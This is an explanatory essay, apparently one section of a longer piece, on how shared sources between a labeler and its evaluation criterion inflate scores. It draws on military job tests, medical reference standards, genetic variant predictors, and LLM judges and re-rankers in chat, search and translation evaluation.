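The US military tried a more expensive solution in the 1980s. It selects recruits and assigns them to jobs with the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which then consisted of ten written tests. The services had usually validated the ASVAB against performance in training, which they measured mainly with more written tests. As the National Research Council observes, someone who is good at written tests will do well on both, so the correlation may be partly spurious. The Job Performance Measurement project therefore developed hands-on tests, in which soldiers performed tasks taken from their jobs.

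The National Research Council's *The Development of Job Performance Measures* (1991) explains how the services built these tests. Analysts listed every task in a job, then narrowed the list to the essential ones, removed tasks too dangerous or costly to test, and turned a sample of the rest into test items. For the grenade launcher alone, the Marine Corps listed five tasks and divided them into 12 subtasks. An Air Force questionnaire about jet engine mechanics' work had 587 questions.

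The project's results show how much the choice of criterion can matter. The Army gave soldiers a written test on what they had learned in training and compared the scores with two criteria, a written test of job knowledge and a hands-on test. The table shows the correlations for four of the nine jobs.

| Army job | With the written job knowledge test | With the hands-on test |
|---|---|---|
| Infantryman | 0.65 | 0.40 |
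| Tank crewman | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Administrative specialist | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Military police | 0.40 | 0.14 |

In all nine jobs, the written test agreed better with the other written test than with the hands-on test. The lower reliability of hands-on scores could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. For one Navy job, the National Research Council put the reliability of the hands-on test at 0.72 and assumed 0.85 for the written one. That difference would reduce a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.60, but the infantrymen's hands-on correlation was 0.40. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. The two written tests share a format, which is contamination if the job requires little reading, but they also both measure knowledge that soldiers need.

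Ratings agreed even less with hands-on performance, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.28 in the nine Army jobs. The ratings were not necessarily wrong, because they may also reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which the National Research Council says hands-on tests do not assess.

Hands-on tests have other weaknesses. They cost more, and they leave out much of what makes work difficult, such as juggling several tasks or improvising when equipment breaks down in combat. People still have to run them, and Gottfredson cites a finding that military instructors who gave such tests often coached the soldiers as if they were training them. The National Research Council also writes that "a job is not a fact of nature", so although a hands-on test replaces opinions about how well a soldier performs, someone still has to judge which tasks matter enough to include.

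Cucina and Hayes (2024), in *E Pluribus Unum?*, argue for combining criteria instead of relying on supervisors' ratings alone. They recommend adding hands-on tests, job knowledge tests and training results. As an example of how little ratings can reveal, they cite a government review of promotions at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, where candidates' average ratings were almost a perfect 5. They also want psychologists to collect ratings from several supervisors and predict what the supervisors agree on, instead of one supervisor's personal view.

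Averaging ratings from several supervisors reduces the effect of their personal quirks but not of a bias they share. Suppose true performance, the shared bias, and the individual supervisor's quirks each account for a third of the variation in a single supervisor's ratings. In an average over many supervisors, the quirks cancel out, and performance and the shared bias each account for half. The average measures performance better, but a test with the same bias also correlates more strongly with it. Majority votes have the same limitation, whether the voters are crowd workers or LLMs. Adding a different method, such as a hands-on test, can reduce the shared bias if the new method does not have it too.

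### From hiring tests to benchmarks

The parts of a validity study correspond fairly well to those of a relabeling experiment:

| Hiring | Relabeling |
|---|---|
| The test or assessor that makes the prediction | The labeler, through the model trained on its labels |
| The supervisor who rates job performance | The author of the benchmark |
| The performance rating | The benchmark's answers |
| The supervisor knows the test score | The benchmark's author sees the machine's labels |
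| One person supplies both judgments | One LLM labels the training data and the benchmark |
| Assessor and supervisor share an idea of a good manager | Labeler and benchmark author share errors or conventions |

The research on assessment centers studied cases where people produced both the ratings and the criteria used to check them, so it applies most directly to human-written benchmarks and their possible bias toward human labels.

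The comparison is inexact in some respects. Validity is a correlation, which depends only on how people compare with one another, so a supervisor who rates everyone a point too high does not change it. A benchmark score counts exact matches, so a lenient labeler scores higher on a lenient benchmark. Relabeling also adds a training step, which removes some of the labeler's errors and keeps others. Finally, a favorable assessment of a manager may lead to a promotion that then seems to confirm it, whereas labeling a passage does not change the passage.

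The military's remedy does not always apply either. A developer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, much as an examiner can watch a soldier repair an engine. But there is no such test for whether a comment is hostile, because that depends partly on what people consider hostile.

AI developers are better off in another respect, because they can measure how much a shared bias adds to a score, which the research on assessment centers never managed to do. They can score a model on thousands of items and change who wrote the answer key while keeping everything else the same. Assessment center studies had a median of only 55 participants, and no company can rerun a manager's career to see how different supervisors would have judged the results.

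## How do medicine and genetics test something that may be better than its reference?

Doctors judge a new diagnostic test against a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. If the new test is better than the reference standard, each case where it is right and the reference is wrong counts as an error. A model that is better than its benchmark has the same problem.

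Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have an infection. The reference standard is an old test that finds 140 of them, and a new test finds the same 140 and another 50. Neither test gives false alarms. The new test is right about 990 patients and the old one about 940. But a study that uses the old test as its reference counts the 50 extra cases as false alarms, so it reports the new test's specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, as 94% instead of 100%.

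BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) describes this problem when researchers judge PCR, which detects a microbe's genetic material, against the older method of growing the microbe in a laboratory. PCR's apparent false positives may be real infections that the older method missed.

When a new test disagrees with its reference, the new test may be right or it may be mistaken. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, discuss a study that compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a single PCR test per patient. CT flagged 97% of the patients with a positive PCR (its sensitivity), but it also flagged 75% of those with a negative one (a specificity of 25%). Since PCR can miss early infections, some of the patients with a negative PCR probably did have COVID-19, but the comparison cannot show how many. *Clinically Adjudicated Reference Standards for Evaluation of Infectious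 Diseases Diagnostics* notes that such a study may measure agreement with an imperfect reference rather than correctness.

### When the new test influences its own reference

A reference can also be wrong in the new test's favor. One cause is incorporation bias, in which the test helps to set its own reference. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid from around the brain. The study's reference was whether neurosurgeons decided to operate. The surgeons had looked at those X-rays and scans before deciding, so the comparison was bound to overstate the images' accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues still consider this reference reasonable because no independent one existed.

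Diagnostic review bias is less direct. The reference is a separate test, but the person interpreting it knows the new test's result and may search harder for signs of disease if that result was positive. One study that compared Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray of the veins, did not report that anyone had read the venograms independently of the ultrasound results.

In machine learning, a benchmark has incorporation bias if its answer key includes the machine labeler's answers. It has review bias if human annotators see those answers before they choose theirs.

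### The fair umpire

When neither of two tests can serve as the reference, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008), in *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, recommend examining the cases where the tests disagree, since only these can show which test is better. They suggest settling these cases with a "fair umpire", which can make mistakes as long as it distinguishes sick from healthy patients and is not biased toward either test. The umpire can be another test, exposure to a known cause of the disease, or a consequence of the disease, such as how patients fare later or whether they respond to treatment.

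Fairness matters more than accuracy. Suppose, for example, that two tests disagree on 100 patients and the new test is right about 70 of them.

| | Fair umpire | Umpire biased toward the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the new test is right | 60% | 60% |
| Correct when the old test is right | 60% | 100% |
| Correct overall | 60% | 72% |
| Cases decided for the new test | 54 | 42 |
| Cases decided for the old test | 46 | 58 |

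The biased umpire is more accurate and still picks the wrong test. If the new test is right in a share *p* of the disagreements, and a fair umpire is right with probability *u* whichever test is correct, then:

- share decided for the new test = 1/2 + (2*p* − 1)(2*u* − 1)/2

This is above one half whenever *p* and *u* both are, so an umpire only slightly better than chance still tends to favor the better test. The margin is small, though, and detecting it takes many disagreements.

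For labels, the equivalent of a fair umpire is an independent criterion, meaning a benchmark whose errors, if any, favor neither labeler. Like a lenient benchmark, an umpire that flags too many patients tends to favor whichever test flags more, even if the umpire and that test are unrelated.

The method ranks the tests but does not show how accurate they are, because both may be wrong about patients on whom they agree. Using the umpire's decisions to correct the reference only where the tests disagree, a practice known as discrepant analysis, introduces a new bias.

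Outcomes can also measure something slightly different from what the researchers want to know. *Tarnished gold* describes a diagnosis as shorthand for similar pathologies that lead to similar outcomes, which makes outcomes a natural way to judge a test. But according to *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, the extra patients that a more sensitive test finds may have a different prognosis, and treatment may harm them more or less than other patients. The new test could therefore correctly identify the disease in these patients even if treatment doesn't help them. Apple's live test of App Store search, which counted downloads, has the same strength and weakness. Neither human assessors nor an LLM decide what users download, but a user may download an app that was not a good answer to the search.

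Medicine has not turned these principles into a standard procedure. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies for methods of establishing a new reference standard and included only 13. Seven were about methods, and six established a reference standard for a particular condition. From these they derived a possible workflow: define what the reference is for, show that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and decide whether a change would improve patient care. They conclude that formal guidance is still needed.

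Five of the six applied studies used a composite reference standard, which combines several tests according to a fixed rule. This can correct the weaknesses of a single test, but incorporation bias returns if the new test is one of the components. The same combination must also apply to every patient. Naaktgeboren (2013) discusses a deep vein thrombosis study that used different references for different patients and wrongly called this a composite. Naaktgeboren warns that this practice can seriously bias estimates of accuracy.

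### When the test and the reference use the same image

Hiding the new test's results does not help if the reference relies on the same incomplete evidence. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, found this problem in most of the studies of AI detection that they reviewed. Apical periodontitis is inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root, usually caused by infection.

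Ordinary dental X-rays show this disease poorly. In a study of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the lesions that tissue examination confirmed. With cone-beam computed tomography (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan, they found 89%. An expert who labels ordinary X-rays will therefore miss many lesions, and a model scored against those labels loses no points for missing the same ones.

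Alkhattab and Bokhary checked where the reference came from in 44 studies:

| Reference | Models that read ordinary X-rays | Models that read CBCT scans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert reading of the same image | 23 | 10 |
| Not stated | 1 | 0 |
| Same image combined with other information | 1 | 1 |
| CBCT scan | 5 | 0 |
| Tissue examination | 1 | 0 |
| Later outcome of treatment | 2 | 0 |

In 34 of the 44 studies, the reference was a reading of the same image or was not stated. Eight used an independent reference, but two of these relied on treatment outcomes years later, which test whether a model can predict how a tooth will fare rather than detect present disease. The 44 studies are not a representative sample. Alkhattab and Bokhary sorted them with the help of Claude Opus 5 and then checked its classifications themselves, which carries some risk of review bias. However, they checked each classification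 against a sentence quoted from the study, and it is usually easy to tell whether a reference came from the same image.

Two evaluations of one family of commercial dental software illustrate how the choice of reference may affect the measured detection rate. When the reference was an expert's and a trainee's reading of the same X-rays, the software found 92.3% of affected teeth. When the reference was CBCT scans, read by two specialists who didn't know the software's results, it found 47.9% and clinicians found 65.3%. The first evaluation covered only 60 teeth and the second 339, and they differed in other ways too, so the reference may explain only part of the gap.

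Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate how many real lesions a high-scoring model would find if it only imitated its human labelers. Suppose the labelers find 27% of real lesions, and the model flags 90% of the teeth they marked as diseased and 2% of the teeth they marked as healthy. It would then find 0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73, or about 26% of real lesions, even though its reported sensitivity is 90%. A real model might do better, because X-rays can contain traces of disease that people overlook. But each lesion it found that the labelers had missed would count as a false alarm, so the reported figures cannot show whether the model is better or worse than its labelers.

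The review distinguishes three properties of a reference:

- **Independence:** whoever determined the reference did not use the data that the test used.
- **Accuracy:** the reference is usually right. A CBCT scan is independent of an ordinary X-ray but still misses about a tenth of lesions.
- **Construct validity:** the reference records the condition that the test is supposed to detect. Experts who mark dark spots on an X-ray are not marking apical periodontitis as such, because some spots have other causes. These made up 5.6% of 1,611 lesions in one series and 42.4% of 236 in another, which included only lesions that surgeons had removed for biopsy.

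A reading of the same image is a legitimate reference if the claim is only about the image. For example, if a model is supposed to mark dark spots the way an expert would, it can fairly be tested against an expert's marks. Alkhattab and Bokhary object only when researchers present the result as detection of the disease. They note that researchers following any of five reporting guidelines are asked to describe their reference, but not to say whether it was independent of the test.

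Many text benchmarks have an advantage over these X-ray studies. An annotator who reads a question and a passage has nearly all the evidence needed to judge whether the passage answers the question. But judging whether the passage is true may require facts that aren't in it, and an annotator who relies on the text alone may be misled by the same confident wording as the model. Even when the text contains everything needed, the annotator and the model can misread it in the same way.

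### Circularity in predicting harmful mutations

Geneticists have a similar problem with programs that predict whether a mutation causes disease. These programs mostly assess missense variants, mutations that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Researchers usually test the programs on clinical databases such as ClinVar, where laboratories submit classifications of variants as harmful ("pathogenic") or harmless ("benign").

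In *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants*, Grimm, Azencott and colleagues (2015) examined ten predictors on five datasets and described two kinds of circularity. In type 1, the same variants appear in the training and test data, so a predictor can score well by memorizing them. In type 2, the variants are different but come from the same protein. If nearly all known variants of a protein have the same label, a predictor can score well just by learning which proteins tend to have harmful variants.

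Test sets can leave a lot of room for type 2 circularity. *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets* (Mahmood, Jung and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 1.6% of the 4,203 genes in one popular test set, VariBench, had both harmful and harmless variants. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a predictor could gain from the gene alone by giving every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously known variants that were harmful. This crude method reached an AUROC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of this reflects real knowledge, since mutations do more harm in some genes than in others, but the method does not help a doctor distinguish two variants of the same gene.

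Even when training and test data don't overlap, a test can be circular in another way. Rastogi and colleagues tested 60 predictors only on variants added to the databases after October 2021, so none of the predictors could have learned from those entries. But laboratories may consult predictors when they classify a new variant. Guidelines from 2015 allowed predictions only as supporting evidence, and more recent recommendations give some predictors more weight. A predictor may therefore have helped to set the labels it is tested on, which is incorporation bias. Rastogi and colleagues could not say how often this had happened, and they call on databases to record the evidence behind each classification.

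### Laboratory assays as a separate source of evidence

Geneticists can avoid clinical labels by measuring a mutation's effects in the laboratory. Mahmood and colleagues collected laboratory results for 11,519 mutations into a test set called UniFun. The table compares the AUROC of two predictors, REVEL and SIFT, on ClinVar and UniFun. REVEL was trained on clinical labels, while SIFT relies on how much a protein varies between species.

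| Predictor | ClinVar | UniFun |
|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 0.945 | 0.630 |
| SIFT | 0.848 | 0.631 |

REVEL's lead of almost 10 points over SIFT disappeared on UniFun, which is better evidence that REVEL's clinical score was inflated than its large drop alone. SIFT also dropped, although it had no clinical labels to memorize, so either UniFun is harder for other reasons or the ClinVar labels partly reflect predictions like SIFT's. The lost lead still does not prove inflation, because REVEL may have learned something about disease that laboratory tests of protein function do not measure.

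Livesey and Marsh (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays is reflective of clinical classification*. They used deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works, for instance by how fast cells containing it grow. These measurements do not depend on clinical labels, which greatly reduces the risk of type 1 circularity. They also compared predictors within one protein at a time, so a predictor gained no advantage from information about which proteins tend to have harmful variants.

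Researchers ranked 97 predictors on assays of 36 proteins, and 83 predictors on clinical labels. SNPred and MetaRNN, both trained on clinical labels, came first and second on the clinical labels but 13th and 18th on the assays. Among predictors that had used no human genetic data, performance on the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.84 for predictors trained on clinical labels, which tended to do better on the clinical benchmark than their assay results would suggest.

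The predictors without human data serve as a control group. If the two benchmarks differed only in what they measure, these predictors should have changed rank too. Livesey and Marsh conclude that circularity almost certainly explains the clinically trained predictors' extra success. This is plausible because the two did not remove training variants from the clinical benchmark. Some of that success could still be real skill at recognizing disease, but two versions of VARITY, a predictor whose developers had tried to limit training bias, showed no such advantage despite learning from clinical labels.

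The same design could test a gain from relabeling. Developers could score the model trained on human labels, the model trained on machine labels, and some unrelated models on both the suspect benchmark and one from a different source. If only the model trained on machine labels did unusually well on the suspect benchmark, this would suggest a shared bias.

Assays have their own weaknesses, which Livesey and Marsh (2026) describe in *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree*. They compared ten leading predictors with assays of 40 proteins. The predictors' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with one another but only 0.43 with the assays. Different assays of the same protein had a correlation of 0.61, so assay noise and differences in what the assays measure explain part of the gap. But the predictors also agree because most rely on the same evidence about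 which amino acids have survived evolution.

This can lead the predictors to make the same mistake. A mutation called A53T in the protein α-synuclein is a known cause of Parkinson's disease, yet all five predictors without human data rated it as relatively harmless, so a vote among them would have been wrong too. The amino acid it introduces is the most common one at that position in related proteins, which makes the mutation look safe based on evolution.

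An assay that measures the wrong thing lacks construct validity and can miss harmful mutations. One assay of the protein PRKN measured whether the protein was stable, so it could miss mutations that leave the protein stable but stop it from working.

Assays can also miss the same variants that predictors miss. Three harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, probably do their damage by disrupting splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and joins the gene's message before making the protein. Nearly all the predictors missed them, and so did assays that used a copy of the gene that needs no splicing. Only an assay that edited the gene in its natural place detected them. The other assays used neither the predictors' output nor their data, but they would still have confirmed the predictors' mistake.

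Finally, assay results can become part of the clinical record. ClinVar lists the MSH2 gene variant S612P as "likely benign". The assay supports this, but all ten predictors rate the variant as damaging. Livesey and Marsh find the predictors more convincing, because the mutation introduces an amino acid that tends to disrupt the protein's structure at that point and appears there in only five of 13,624 related sequences. The laboratory that submitted the clinical label had used the assay as evidence, so the label and the assay are not independent evidence against the predictors.

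## How much does a score rise when labeler and judge are related?

Different LLMs learn from much of the same evidence, as do different programs that predict harmful mutations. Developers train LLMs on overlapping collections of public text, so a misconception that is common online can end up in models from several companies. Developers also train new models on the output of existing ones, which can pass on the older models' errors and habits. Two models that follow similar instructions also tend to treat borderline cases alike. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that a search system may absorb parts of an automatic evaluator's method without its developers knowing, for instance through its training data.

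Two models are related if they are identical, they belong to the same family, or one was trained on the other's output. When one LLM labels training data and a related LLM judges the model trained on it, that model may get a matching advantage, the extra score that comes from its labels and the judging criterion having a similar source. Researchers have measured this advantage, or something close to it, in chatbots, search engines and translation systems.

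### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among each question's three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

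On the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and having the same base architecture added another 7.6. But accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often than weak ones did, even across different companies and architectures. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only a small part of the overlap.

This kind of agreement makes it easier for a less accurate labeler to outscore a more accurate one. In the earlier example, the human labeler is 92% accurate, the machine 88% and the benchmark 90%. With four options per question, if a labeler and the benchmark choose the same wrong answer a third of the time when both are wrong, the machine outscores the human once it is wrong on more than 38% of the questions the benchmark gets wrong. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 33%.

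However, models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People presumably fall for the same ones. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. This would affect strong models most, because they make fewer real errors, so it may explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement.

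Models' errors still overlapped heavily in 2026. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the others often outvoted it.

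Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. Because of shared errors, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by the most for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models.

To measure similarity between models of different accuracy, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA:

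- CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if they made their mistakes independently. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as expected, and a positive value means that they agree more often.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured how similar each model was to each judge separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges by getting the same questions right. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.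 For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

### People resemble one another too

Many tasks have no answer key, so we can only measure which graders agree with each other. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025), experts graded 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language, using nine criteria that ranged from the choice of material to grammar. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B then graded the same reviews with the same general guidance.

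In virtually every comparison, the LLMs agreed with one another far more than with the experts, and the experts nearly always agreed with one another more than with the LLMs. A benchmark graded by a member of either group would therefore favor other members of that group. On the use of connecting words, the LLMs' scores consistently differed from the experts' by more than a point on a ten-point scale. Since an essay has no correct grade, this could be an error on either side or a difference in conventions.

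A human-labeled benchmark can also favor a model trained on the same people's work. Geva and colleagues (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied language datasets in which crowd workers wrote both the questions and the answers. In such projects, a few workers often produce most of the examples. Models often did worse on examples from workers who had contributed nothing to the training data, and did better when the input identified the worker who wrote each example. Developers usually split a dataset into training and test items at random, so the same workers' examples appear in both sets and the score partly measures how well the model has learned those workers' habits. The effect is not due to labels alone, because the workers also chose the topics and wording.

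### Preference leakage in chat models

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on related labelers and judges. The experiment used three LLMs, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, both to write training data and to judge the results. Each LLM answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, producing three "students" from each model. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have involved another LLM's output.

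Next, each of the three LLMs compared the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks, the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0. Write WR(*i*, *j*) for the win rate of the student trained on LLM *i*'s answers when LLM *j* is the judge. The leakage score measures how much better each student does under its own teacher than under the other student's teacher. Li and colleagues define it relative to the average of the two win rates, which simplifies to:

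- leakage score = ½ × [ (WR(*i*, *i*) − WR(*i*, *j*)) / (WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − WR(*j*, *i*)) / (WR(*j*, *j*) + WR(*j*, *i*)) ]

If two equally good students each win 60% of comparisons when their own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other teacher is, the leakage score is 20%.

| Student model | Teachers, who are also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
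| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |

If the two students were equally good, the highest score, 37.1%, would mean that each won about 69% of comparisons when its own teacher judged and 31% when the other teacher did. A developer who used the teacher as the judge could easily think better training data had caused that lead.

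The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that both favored the same student for its style. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the two judges with each other. For the same reason, a high score shows that the judges disagree in a way that benefits their own students, but not how far either departs from what people would choose.

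A smaller test did include human judgments. Li and colleagues collected comparisons in which people had chosen between an answer from a student of GPT-4, such as the open model Vicuna, and an answer from another model. They then had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 sometimes picked its student when people had preferred the other model, and sometimes did the reverse. The first error was more frequent by 17.8 percentage points, or by 7.3 points after a correction that estimated the bias on separate examples. GPT-4 therefore favored its students more than people did, but the test can't show whether this was because the students resembled GPT-4 or because their answers had other qualities that GPT-4 rates more highly than people do.

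The closeness of the relationship mattered too. Li and colleagues tested this with Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash:

| Relation between the LLM that wrote the data and the judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

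The second row shows that a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model almost unchanged in strength. The last row may understate the effect of belonging to the same model family, because the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker and may have judged less consistently.

Much of the effect seems to come from style. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping the content. Removing the original style reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The effect occurred even though the judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers.

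These results apply only partly to relabeling. The students in the main experiment learned from whole answers, so they could copy their teacher's style, whereas a label such as "relevant" has no style. In a variant closer to relabeling, the teachers only chose the better of two existing answers, and the students learned from those choices. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% in the main experiment. Leakage was also lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones. Labels for a clearly defined target may therefore bring a much smaller matching advantage than the headline figures suggest.

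### Search results sorted by their own judge

A search engine often uses a fast method to find candidate passages, then a slower model, the re-ranker, to sort them by relevance. An LLM that judges search results also assesses relevance, so a developer can use the same LLM as both judge and re-ranker.

The danger became clear after the 2024 round of TREC, a series of search evaluations. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared human assessors with Umbrela, a tool that uses GPT-4o to grade passages, and concluded that the automatic grades could replace human ones for comparing systems. The rankings of 75 systems by human and automatic grades had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means that two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 means that they disagree on half of the pairs.

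*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) objected that developers could exploit an LLM judge such as Umbrela. Clarke's team had entered a system built to do this, which collected passages from 15 preliminary searches and sorted them using GPT-4o's judgments. The automatic evaluation ranked the system 5th, but human assessors ranked it 28th. Using different prompts from Umbrela's did not make the system independent of its judge.

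Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They re-sorted the results of all the submitted systems by Umbrela's grades and scored them again with the same grades. They used NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for putting the most relevant passages first. Twelve systems scored above 0.95. By human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The two rankings also agreed less than before:

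| Systems compared | Kendall's τ before re-ranking | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top 60 systems, the share of pairs that people and Umbrela ordered differently rose from 8% to 18% after the re-ranking, but among the top 20, most of the disagreement was already there. Re-sorting every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank consistently even with a fair judge. People assessed only 27 queries, so chance also has a considerable effect. The drop in τ is therefore weaker evidence of circularity than the scores above 0.95.

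Those scores are an extreme case because the re-ranker had Umbrela's grades for the test passages, so a nearly perfect score was almost guaranteed. A model trained on Umbrela's labels would have to predict its grades for new passages and would make some mistakes. The gap of at least 0.23 is also not entirely due to re-ranking, because LLM judges are often more lenient than humans to begin with. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), BM25, a simple method based on matching words, had an NDCG of 0.506 with human labels and 0.712 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels.

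Re-ranking by Umbrela's labels also consistently improved the systems in the simulation by human grades. A second system from Clarke's team, which re-ranked TREC's baseline with an LLM, moved from 9th to 4th place in the human evaluation and from 7th to 3rd in the automatic one. Dietz and colleagues consider the improvement under human assessment a valid reason to use such a tool inside a search engine, and object only to evaluating the result with the same tool. A developer who did both would have a real gain but an exaggerated measurement of it, and could not tell from the automatic score alone how much of the measured gain was real.

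Balog and colleagues found a sharper reversal. They built an ideal ranking by sorting passages according to human labels, and compared it with rankings by LLMs. On queries from TREC 2019, the ideal ranking led a Gemini re-ranker by 0.892 to 0.747 under human labels. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, it trailed by 0.864 to 0.947. Balog and colleagues see this as a strong bias toward LLM-based rankers. But the human half of the comparison is circular too, since they built the ideal ranking from the same human labels that they then scored it with, and it was bound to win. The experiment shows that each source of labels favors rankings that resemble it, and leaves open which labels are better. ("Must human judgment be the standard?" is a separate question.)

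Unlike the judges in the chat experiment, the search judges do not seem to have responded to style. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge them again. The ideal ranking scored 0.883 with the original passages and 0.868 with the rewritten ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight existing re-rankers as judges. They came from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families and ranged from 220 million to 32 billion parameters. Each judge evaluated BM25 alone and BM25 followed by each of the eight re-rankers. Judges tended to give the highest scores to their own re-ranker and others in the same family. For instance, both RankLLaMA judges ranked their own re-ranker first and the other RankLLaMA re-ranker second.

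A re-ranker almost automatically rates its own ranking highly here, because it sorted the passages by the same scores it uses to judge them, so its ratings of other re-rankers are more informative. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges each rated the other's family second best and placed Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to BM25 alone. Unlike the other two, Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it decides. But by human labels from 2019, the smallest Rank1 scored 0.402 on a measure of ranking quality, clearly above BM25's 0.248 and not far below the smaller RankLLaMA's 0.457. Re-rankers that work in a similar way can evidently be biased toward one another even if they belong to different families.

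The human labels may also have understated Rank1's performance. People had assessed only about 85% of the passages in its top ten, compared with 96% for RankLLaMA, and unassessed passages usually count as irrelevant. When assessors have looked mainly at passages found by older systems, a new system can score lower because it finds different ones.

A judge could agree well with human assessors and still favor re-rankers from its own family. On the 2022 data, the smallest Rank1 judge agreed with human assessors slightly better than Umbrela (kappa of 0.425 against 0.421), yet the Rank1 judges favored Rank1 re-rankers. This can happen because agreement is averaged over all passages, while the advantage a re-ranker gets from a related judge depends on the passages where the judge and the assessors disagree.

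### Translation metrics that influence what they measure

Translation researchers have long used automatic metrics to score translations, and they also use them to build better systems. When the same metric or a related one is used for both, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. Interference is direct if researchers use the metric to choose among a system's translations at test time, and indirect if the metric influences the system's training, for instance because they used it to select the training data. Relabeling is closer to indirect interference.

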